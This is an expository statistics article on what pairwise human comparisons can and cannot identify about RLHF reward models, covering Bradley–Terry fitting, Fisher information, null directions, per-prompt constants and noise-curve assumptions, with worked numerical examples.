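# Identifiability and confidence bounds for reward models fitted to human preferences

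## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers of language models fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train the language model or to pick the best of several drafts. The whole training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody knows how to write rules for qualities such as tact or a sensible amount of detail. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

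The data are human choices, and the reward model's scores are the numbers that best fit those choices. Because rewards are not observed directly, this raises the statistical questions of which features of the scores the choices can determine (identifiability) and how uncertain the estimates of those features are (confidence bounds).

### One comparison

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries conversed with 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record used to fit a reward model contains only the prompt x, the two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the preferred response, so it doesn't show why the person preferred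 that response or how strongly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a usable model of their choices has to allow for noise.

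The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on their reward difference, through the logistic function σ:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the first has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. That chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if higher by 2, and 99.3% if higher by 5. The reward difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first response wins.

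Suppose a candidate reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer, and the person chose the Ramaphosa answer. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.88, so the comparison adds log 0.88, or −0.13, to the model's log-likelihood. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, the term would have been log 0.12, or −2.13. The sum of these terms over all comparisons is the log-likelihood of the dataset, and the parameter values that maximize it are the maximum-likelihood estimate. Machine-learning papers usually flip the sign, take the average and call the result a loss, which is minimized by the same parameter values.

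Adding up the terms assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the 36 pairs from one ranking aren't. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, and fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. This prevented the overfitting, but the 36 pairs still came from one person's ranking and so were not 36 separate pieces of evidence.

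### From a table of scores to a neural network

In the oldest version of the model every item simply has its own score θ. If wᵢⱼ counts how often item i beat item j, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

summed over all ordered pairs. The software guide *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) fits this to citations among four statistics journals, where a citation counts as a win for the journal cited. *Biometrika* beat *Communications in Statistics* by 730 to 33. With *Biometrika* fixed at zero by convention (adding a constant to every score changes no prediction), the estimates are −2.95 for *Communications in Statistics*, −0.48 for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and 0.27 for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B*. The gap of 2.95 implies that *Biometrika* wins 95.0% of its contests with *Communications in Statistics*, against 95.7% in the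 data. Three numbers do a decent job of summarising six match-ups.

A table of scores is no use for a language model, because almost every response it produces is new and has no entry. The remedy is to score features of the response. It is also old: according to the history in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall made ability a linear combination of features in 1973, and Böckenholt recast the model as a special case of logistic regression in 1988. Let φ(x, y) be a list of features and w a list of weights, so that r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). For each comparison let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Then

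ℓ(w) = Σ log σ(w·d).

Fitting a linear reward model to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The regression has no intercept, since any constant in the score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The log-likelihood is concave, so a fitting routine can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

Modern reward models keep the same likelihood but replace the hand-made features with a neural network. Engineers take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and attach a "head" that turns the network's last internal representation into one number. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that representation has 4,096 entries. If the engineers freeze the network and fit only a linear head, the model is a logistic regression with 4,096 features. Usually they train everything together, so the features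 change along with their weights and the log-likelihood is no longer concave. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, so training usually stops before it reaches a maximum-likelihood estimate.

### A running example: accuracy and length

Two features are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let the reward be

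r = α × accuracy + λ × length,

where accuracy is the share of a response's factual claims that are correct, from 0 to 1, and length is in hundreds of words. In the South African pair GPT-4's answer was correct and ran to 33 words, while its rival was wrong and ran to two. The reward difference is therefore α + 0.31λ. The person's choice fits a taste for truth, a taste for length, or some of each.

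Length is worth including as a feature because it repeatedly predicts real votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with feature differences to 127,092 votes and found that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, with a 95% interval of 5.7% to 10.6%. They reasonably decline to call this a bias, since a longer answer may also be more complete. They also warn that length, bold text and lists tend to occur together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The leaderboard Arena.ai has corrected for length and formatting in its default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same correction to its own ratings.

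Fitted reward models don't always favour longer answers, so even the sign of λ has to be estimated. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers that averaged 171 words and padded versions of the same answers that averaged 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often in both cases. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, penalised the padded answers so heavily that they preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

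An invented dataset of 200 comparisons illustrates the fit. In the first 100, the two responses are equally long, but one is entirely accurate and the other entirely wrong, and people choose the accurate one 88 times. In the other 100, the responses are equally accurate but one is 100 words longer, and people choose the longer one 62 times. Each half involves only one weight, so the maximum-likelihood estimates are the observed log odds: α = log(88/12) = 1.99 and λ = log(62/38) = 0.49.

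### How much one comparison can tell

The Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves as the weights move. A sharp curve means that slightly wrong weights already fit noticeably worse. For one comparison, let d now be the first response's features minus the second's, let p = σ(w·d) be the probability that the first wins, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood is

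y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so differentiating with respect to w gives the gradient (y − p)d. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where ddᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of d. The outcome y has dropped out, so there is nothing left to average over, and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information:

I(w) = p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

These matrices add across independent comparisons. The matrix for a single comparison has curvature only along d. In the South African pair, any change to α and λ that keeps α + 0.31λ fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, so that comparison gives no information about such a change.

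Near-certain choices carry little information because of the factor p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a 99% comparison carries about a twenty-fifth as much information as an even one with the same feature difference. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which offers little insight into the strength of either. The gradient is also small when the favourite wins, only 0.01d at p = 0.99. An upset yields a gradient 99 times as large but happens once in a hundred comparisons. Under the model, a reward difference of 5 produces one upset in about 150 choices and a difference of 8 produces one in about 3,000, so a few dozen unanimous choices show that the difference is large but very little about how large.

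Pairs that split the vote evenly are not always the most informative, because two nearly identical responses also do so, and their feature difference d is close to zero. Shen and colleagues therefore look for pairs that differ a lot in their features but whose outcomes are still uncertain. With a single feature, information is proportional to z²σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the reward difference. This peaks at z ≈ 2.4, when the favoured response wins about 92% of the time. Beyond that, the larger feature difference no longer makes up for the more predictable outcome.

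In the invented dataset, the information about α is 100 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 10.6, and the information about λ is 100 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 23.6. The standard error here is one over the square root of the information, which gives 0.31 for α and 0.21 for λ. The estimate of α, the weight on accuracy, is less precise because people were more decisive about accuracy.

### Estimates, intervals and identifiability

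An estimate is a best guess, here α = 1.99 and λ = 0.49. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value with a stated frequency, usually 95%, if the study were repeated many times. That frequency describes the procedure, not any one range. A confidence region extends the idea to several parameters at once, and here it would be an area of the plane with α on one axis and λ on the other. The simplest method, the Wald interval, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.39 to 2.60 for α and 0.09 to 0.89 for λ.

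Sometimes no finite confidence interval exists, because of either structural or practical non-identifiability. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for differential-equation models in biology, and it also applies to reward models.

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable when its value can be changed, and the other parameters adjusted to compensate, without changing the predicted choices at all. More data of the same kind cannot then show which value is correct. For example, if the accurate response in every pair were also exactly 100 words longer than the other, the choices could determine the sum α + λ but not either weight separately.

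A parameter is practically non-identifiable when the choices determine it in principle, but the available data leave its confidence interval unbounded on at least one side. If the dataset held only 12 comparisons between equally long responses, and the accurate response had won all 12, the confidence interval for α would have a lower bound but no upper bound.

### How the fitted reward is used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it shifts the distribution of responses away from the original. A standard measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π (a language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x) and a reference policy π₀, it is the average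 of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π.

If no two responses tie in score, the divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. Each response has a rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Under the reference policy u is uniform, while under best-of-N it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N responses. It is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64, so it grows slowly with the number of drafts.

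The more thorough use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own weights. The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is typically the model as it stood before this stage and β sets the price of moving away from it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to summaries of Reddit posts, gives two purposes for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. Developers still work this way, though often alongside rewards from automatic checkers in mathematics and coding. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model, with a linear length penalty on top. In the running example, that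 penalty amounts to lowering λ by hand.

Liu and colleagues set out the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference policy is equally likely to produce two responses, the optimised policy favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of exp(reward difference/β), so the size of the reward difference matters as well as its sign. With β at 0.5, the interval for α found above means that an accurate answer could be anywhere from 16 to 180 times as likely as an equally long wrong one.

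Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the drafts, but that ranking also depends on the weights. With the estimated weights of 1.99 and 0.49, a wholly wrong answer scores the same as a wholly accurate one if it is about 400 words longer. No pair in the invented dataset differed in length by more than 100 words, so the 400-word figure is an extrapolation. Given one accurate draft and one wrong draft 500 words longer, best-of-N would return the wrong one.

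## What comparisons can never reveal about a reward

More data would narrow the intervals for α and λ, but it cannot determine features of a reward that are structurally non-identifiable. We can use a formal definition to work out which features those are.

### The definition

A statistical model gives each parameter value θ a probability distribution P_θ over possible data. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for modellers in biology, calls a model identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions. That is a demand on all the parameters at once, and often only one number computed from them matters. A quantity h(θ) is structurally identifiable if

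P_θ = P_θ′ implies h(θ) = h(θ′)

and structurally non-identifiable if some pair of parameter values breaks the implication. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) defines identifiability this way for functions of the parameters as well as for single parameters. Here h can therefore be a weight, a score or a reward difference, and one of these may be identifiable while another is not.

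The Bradley–Terry model makes the condition concrete. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one reward difference. Two reward functions r and r′ therefore predict the same choices if and only if

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) for every pair that people compare.

Unlimited choices reveal the reward difference within each compared pair, plus anything that follows from those differences and the assumed form of the reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the usual training loss recovers the true choice probabilities on almost every pair that the collection procedure produces, if the Bradley–Terry model can represent people's choices. The guarantee doesn't cover any other pair.

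Identifiability depends on which pairs people see. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition, and notes that much of the literature assumes identifiability without defining it.

### A free constant for every prompt

Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to a reward r(x, y) gives a new reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), that fits the comparisons equally well. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A developer could add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the log-likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". If an answer about South Africa scores 4 and a poem written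 for a different prompt scores 2, the comparisons provide no grounds for calling the answer better than the poem.

A trained network still gives every response a score, and these scores carry some information even across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied the filtering of training data by reward score, which requires comparing responses to different prompts. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. Using the raw scores of six open reward models, the mean helpfulness of the selected responses was 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection.

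They then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This did not change the rankings within any prompt, but the helpfulness of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The model with the largest drop was one of three that their developers had trained on pairwise preferences, using a loss that does not determine the per-prompt offsets. Its useful offsets presumably came from the network sharing weights across prompts, and there is no guarantee that they will be useful elsewhere.

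Absolute ratings can supply information that comparisons leave out. In a matched experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added each prompt's mean human rating as a training target. The set selected with this target scored 0.118 points higher than the set selected without it, even though the model trained without it ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%).

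### Directions that no pair tests

For a linear reward r = w·φ(x, y), the reward differences between compared pairs are the entries of Dw, where each row of the matrix D is the feature difference of one pair. Replacing w with w + n leaves all these reward differences unchanged exactly when n lies in the null space of D (Dn = 0).

Suppose the running example gains a third feature, equal to 1 if the response is in French and 0 if it is in English, with weight μ. Suppose also that both responses in every pair are in the same language. With columns for accuracy, length and French, three typical rows of D are

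(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0).

The last column is all zeros, so the vector (0, 0, 1) lies in the null space. The choices can determine α and λ, but μ can take any value. Features of the prompt, such as its topic, always produce a column of zeros because the two responses share a prompt. In a linear reward, the contribution of these features is the per-prompt constant discussed earlier.

A null direction can also involve more than one feature. If the accurate response is always exactly 100 words longer than the other response, every row of D is (1, 1, 0) or its negative, so (1, −1, 0) lies in the null space and the data determine only the sum α + λ. Two features that only tend to occur together, such as length and lists in the Compar:IA votes, do not create a null direction.

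The data determine the reward difference of a new pair exactly when its feature difference is a weighted sum of the rows of D, which are the feature differences of the compared pairs. This holds for every new pair only if the rows span the whole feature space. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual condition for identifying a linear Bradley–Terry reward. A linear head on 4,096 features therefore needs at least 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent feature differences.

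The Fisher information is zero along exactly the directions that the comparisons cannot identify. Along a direction n, it equals the sum of p(1 − p)(d·n)² over the comparisons. Since p(1 − p) is never zero, the sum vanishes only if d·n = 0 for every pair. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a case study of power systems, uses the null space of the Fisher information to find the unidentifiable parameter combinations. In general, this check is valid only near the parameter value where one computes the matrix, but for a linear reward it holds everywhere because D does not depend on w.

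A version of this problem arises in language model leaderboards, where a Bradley–Terry model gives each language model its own score. If a statistician adds a weight for a fixed property of the models, such as parameter count, changes in the individual scores can fully offset any change in that weight, so comparisons can't determine it. Fang and colleagues call such properties static covariates and show that estimating their weights requires extra constraints. Answer length varies from one comparison to the next, so statisticians can estimate its effect separately and correct for it.

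### Items that no chain of comparisons connects

When a reward model is a table with one score per item, the compared pairs form a graph with items as points and comparisons as lines. If a path joins A to C through B, the data determine the difference between their scores, because (A − B) + (B − C) = A − C. If no path joins two groups of items, one can add a constant to every score in one group without changing the prediction for any compared pair.

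Take four answers to one prompt. A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, C beats D in 80 of 100, and nobody compares either of the first two answers with either of the others. The estimated differences are log(60/40) = 0.41 and log(80/20) = 1.39. Both of these sets of scores fit perfectly:

- A = 0.41, B = 0, C = 1.39, D = 0
- A = 5.41, B = 5, C = 1.39, D = 0

A best-of-4 selection returns C under one and A under the other.

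Software can hide this problem by adding a small penalty on squared scores, a common way to stabilise a fit. The penalty picks out a unique answer by centring each group on zero, which gives roughly 0.20 for A, −0.20 for B, 0.69 for C and −0.69 for D. C ranks first only because it beat D more decisively than A beat B, which is no evidence about how C compares with A. Wieland and colleagues make the same criticism of informative priors in Bayesian fits, which fix the computation but hide the non-identifiability. They say modellers should use such priors only when they rest on real prior knowledge.

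The comparison graph for language-model preference data splits into at least one separate piece per prompt, because people rank responses to the same prompt and never compare responses across prompts. A table of scores for the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would therefore have at least 33,000 free constants. A reward based on shared features can connect the prompts. If people reveal how much they value accuracy on one prompt, a linear reward applies that weight to all the others. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes in an appendix on identifiability that this helps only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

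Pukdee and colleagues measure connectedness with a connectivity degree, which applies to tabular, linear and neural network rewards. For two candidate reward functions, they divide the mean squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs by how much the candidates disagree about responses to the same prompt in the test distribution. The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is zero, candidates that are indistinguishable on the training data can still disagree on the test distribution. For a linear reward, it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

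They computed a version of connectivity for linear heads on a frozen Llama model, each fitted to 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets, and tested the heads on general instruction-following comparisons labelled by another reward model. Two datasets that emphasise safety had connectivity of 0.00009 and 0.0003, and their heads predicted 74% to 75% of the test labels. SHP, a broader dataset, had connectivity of 0.0015, and its head reached 78%. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since training pairs from UltraFeedback, the source of the test comparisons, had connectivity of only 0.0009 but produced a head that reached 82%. They attribute this to larger reward margins. None of the four values is zero, so the problem in these cases is weak evidence, which more data can fix.

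### Choosing a zero point

Now suppose people also compare B with C eight times, and B wins six. The graph is now connected, and B's score exceeds C's by log(6/2) = 1.10. Only the common constant is still free. One can remove it by fixing a single score at zero or requiring the scores to sum to zero. Any other linear constraint also works if adding the same nonzero constant to every score would violate it. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) points out that a graph in several pieces needs one constraint for each piece.

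Each reward difference here has its own comparisons, so its variance is one over their information: 1/24 for A − B, 1/1.5 for B − C and 1/16 for C − D. These variances add along the chain. The results under two constraints are:

| | Estimate, D = 0 | Standard error | Estimate, sum = 0 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.89 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| B | 2.48 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| C | 1.39 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
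| D | 0 | 0 | −1.69 | 0.45 |
| A − B | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| A − C | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| C − D | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

The standard error of A's score halves when the constraint changes, even though the data are the same, because the score is A's lead over D in one column and A's lead over the average of all four in the other. The differences in the lower rows mean the same thing in both columns, so their estimates and standard errors do not change.

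One can't compute those rows from the single-score errors either. Under the sum constraint, treating the errors of A and B as independent gives √(0.44² + 0.42²) = 0.61 for their difference, three times the correct 0.20. The two errors are strongly correlated because most of the uncertainty in both comes from the eight comparisons between B and C.

In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) analyse a survey from March 2020 in which their statistics department asked its members to choose between online activities. It collected 750 comparisons of 21 activities from 52 people. A standard R package set the score of "Virtual Meeting" to zero because it came first in the file. Only eight comparisons involved that activity, so all the others had very wide intervals. Under the sum constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and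 most of the rest had fairly narrow ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint minimises the total variance of the scores, and they recommend it. It makes for a better chart, but the choice of constraint doesn't affect reward differences, which are what matter for a reward model.

### Rewards spread over many steps

Many AI systems act in steps, and a reward function may score each step separately. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what people's comparisons of whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) can determine about such a reward function. The reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount rate γ below 1. In the paper's model,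 the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is the logistic function of the first trajectory's return minus the second's.

The main ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, equal to zero at states where the task has ended, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Along a trajectory the additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Suppose a response consists of two sentences with rewards 3 and 1, and ignore discounting. Setting Φ to −3 after the first sentence and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 0 and 4. The total is still 4, so comparisons of complete responses can't show how much of it came from each sentence.

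Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on transitions the agent can never reach. Their theorem requires the potential Φ to have the same value at every starting state, because people may compare trajectories with different starting states. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, which both responses share, so Φ can differ from prompt to prompt. The per-prompt constant c(x) is −Φ(x). If people could also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, the shaping ambiguity would disappear.

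We can treat the optimal policy as one more quantity to identify. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for an application if all the rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same output. Potential shaping is harmless when the output is an optimal policy, since a 1999 proof shows that it never changes which policies are optimal. Ambiguity about the rewards of unreachable transitions is also harmless, provided the agent stays in the environment where people made the comparisons. If it moves to one where it can reach those transitions, their arbitrary rewards can change which policies are optimal.

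Learning a reward from demonstrations is riskier than learning it from comparisons when the environment may change. An expert's policy depends only on the average reward over the possible next states, so one outcome's reward can rise and another's fall without changing the policy. If the probabilities of those outcomes change, the averages change too. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can vary with the next state, the expected reward can take any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ.

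Comparisons also can't show how a reward is divided among several objectives. If the score is helpfulness plus harmlessness, ordinary choices determine only the sum. Drago and colleagues let people also answer "incomparable" when two objectives conflict. Under their model, even unlimited data can't determine which of two objectives is which, or the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of them fit equally well. The policy that maximises the objectives' total is the same in every case, but the best policy may differ if a developer weights one objective more heavily than the rest.

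### Weights and the function they compute

Neural networks have a further ambiguity that has nothing to do with preferences. Take a small reward network with one hidden layer,

r(z) = Σ aⱼ max(0, bⱼ·z),

where z represents the prompt and response. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming weights b and outgoing weights a, reorders the sum and leaves r unchanged. Ten units already allow 3,628,800 orderings. One can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight, or use any other positive factor, and again compute the same function.

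Reordered copies of a network generally sit at separate points in parameter space, so a single weight can still be identifiable locally, within a small neighbourhood. The rescaling symmetry instead traces a continuous curve along which the Fisher information is zero. The Fisher information of such a network is therefore singular even if people have compared every pair of responses, and the number of zero eigenvalues doesn't show how many comparisons are missing.

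A change in the weights matters only if it alters the function. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) defines an unknown function as identifiable if equal outputs always imply equal functions. By that standard, r is not identifiable under any parameterisation, because comparisons cannot determine c(x), but the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is identifiable for the prompts and responses that the comparisons cover. A confidence interval for a single network weight therefore means very little, while an interval for a reward difference has a clear meaning and stays the same when the weights are reordered or rescaled without changing the function.

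### What an optimiser can tolerate

Permuting units does not affect optimisation, because every response keeps its score. Per-prompt constants change the scores, but they do not affect the outcome of best-of-N selection or KL-penalised training. Best-of-N ranks responses to a single prompt, so a common constant cannot change the winner. In KL-penalised training, adding c(x) multiplies the optimal policy's weight on every response to x by exp(c(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised to sum to one. The constants do matter if a developer pools responses across prompts or sets an absolute threshold, such as "show no answer that scores below zero".

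A null direction is harmless if the policy has no control over the feature. A language model doesn't choose the topic of its prompt, so an arbitrary weight on topic affects nothing. But it does choose the language of its answer, so an arbitrary weight on language can change its behavior. Setting μ to 1 or −1 fits every same-language comparison equally well. With β at 0.5, however, setting μ to 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of a French answer over an equally accurate and equally long English one by 7.4, while setting it to −1 divides those odds by 7.4.

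Training on more pairs of answers in the same language won't determine μ, the reward's weight on French. The gradient from each comparison is a multiple of d, the difference between the two answers' features. The French entry of d is zero, so gradient descent leaves μ at its starting value, and a penalty on large weights pulls it to zero. Setting μ to zero assumes that people who ask a question in English don't mind getting the answer in French. Comparisons between a French and an English answer to the same question would test that assumption.

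## How assumptions about the human judge fix or blur the reward

Unlimited comparisons of two responses would show how often people prefer one to the other, but converting that frequency into a reward difference requires a model of how people choose. So far that model has been Bradley–Terry, applied as if every choice came from the same judge. Some features of a fitted reward come from these assumptions rather than from the data.

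### Reward scale and the judge's consistency

Some judges are more careful than others. Let k measure how consistently a judge acts on a reward difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(k × (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

With k near zero the judge is practically flipping a coin, and with a large k the judge nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. The choices depend only on the product of k and the reward difference. A difference of 2 with k = 1 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning, and so does a difference of 1 with k = 2. Doubling every reward and halving k changes no choice probability, so comparisons can't determine either one separately. (Many papers write the same model with a temperature, which is 1/k.)

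The Bradley–Terry model fixes k at 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by assuming that the score difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly one. The estimate α = 1.99 in the running example is therefore the weight on accuracy in units of the judges' noise.

Another convention that works is to require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and to estimate the temperature separately. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to infer how one user trades off several quality scores. Under this convention, the running example has weights of 0.80 and 0.20, with k = 2.48. The ratio of the weights is unchanged, so a wrong answer still needs about 400 extra words to tie with an accurate one.

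The scale of the reward doesn't affect best-of-N, but it does affect KL-penalised training. With β at 0.5, a weight of 1.99 on accuracy multiplies the reference policy's odds of an accurate answer over an equally long wrong one by exp(1.99/0.5), or 54. If the developer hires people who care just as much about accuracy but work in a hurry, so that k halves, the accurate answer wins 73% of comparisons instead of 88%. The fitted weight then drops to 1.00 and the factor to 7. With judges twice as consistent as the original ones, the factor would be about 2,900. A value of β that suits one team of labellers can therefore be much too weak or too strong for another.

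One remedy is to limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. Rescaling the reward then changes the penalty weight β that corresponds to the limit, but does not change the policy. The developer still has to choose the limit, but its meaning no longer depends on how noisy the labellers were.

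All this assumes a single k for every comparison. (Variation in k also distorts confidence intervals, which a later section covers.) *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention vary from pair to pair and adds a default leaning that has nothing to do with the reward, such as a habit of picking the first response shown. The log odds of a choice become

default + attention × reward difference.

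An 88% win rate has log odds of 1.99. With full attention, this could come from a reward difference of 1.99 and no default, or from a reward difference of −1 and a default of 2.99 in favour of the worse response. If every pair may have its own default, any reward fits the data perfectly. If the defaults are zero, the response that wins more often must have the higher reward, since attention can't be negative, but the size of the difference is still arbitrary. A larger network or more labels of the same kind won't resolve either ambiguity.

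### The noise curve determines the size of the gaps

Using the logistic function assumes a particular distribution of noise in the judge's perception. Suppose a judge perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. The probability of preferring y₁ is then F(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, F is logistic. If they are normally distributed, F is a normal cumulative distribution. If they have heavy tails, as Cauchy errors do, the probability approaches certainty very slowly as the difference in reward grows.

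Each curve converts the same win rate into a different reward difference. Since the reward scale is arbitrary, the table sets the difference for a 62% win rate to 1 under every curve.

| Distribution of the error difference | Gap at 62% | Gap at 88% | Gap at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Normal | 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Logistic | 1 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 6.4 | 80 |

In the invented dataset of 200 comparisons, answers with an extra 100 words won 62% of the time, and accurate answers beat wrong ones 88% of the time. The uniform, normal, logistic and Cauchy noise curves all reproduce both rates exactly. But a wrong answer ties with an accurate one when it is about 320 words longer under uniform noise, 380 under normal, 410 under logistic and 640 under Cauchy. If a wrong draft is 500 words longer than an accurate one, best-of-N returns the wrong draft under the first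 three curves and the accurate one under Cauchy.

Any increasing curve from reward gap to win probability that gives equal rewards a 50% chance will assign the higher reward to the response that wins more often, and a larger gap to a pair with a higher win rate. The ratio between gaps, however, depends on the curve, especially for pairs where one response wins far more often than the other.

Comparing responses in threes can test the assumed curve from reward difference to choice probability, because the reward difference between A and C must equal the A–B difference plus the B–C difference. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time with logistic noise, 91.1% with normal noise and 85.2% with Cauchy noise. Ruling out Cauchy doesn't take many comparisons. The gap between logistic and normal is so small that it takes about 2,800 comparisons of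 A with C to reach two standard errors, even if the other two rates are known exactly.

Kallus uses this additivity to show that reward gaps can be recovered up to scale without assuming logistic noise. The data must include enough triples, with all three pairs compared and gaps of every relevant size. Any two rewards that predict the same choices under some increasing curve must then have proportional gaps. Preference datasets with a single pair of responses per prompt don't contain such triples, so the gap sizes come from the assumed curve and any form the developer assumes for the reward, such as linearity in length.

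### Judging the outcome or judging the decision

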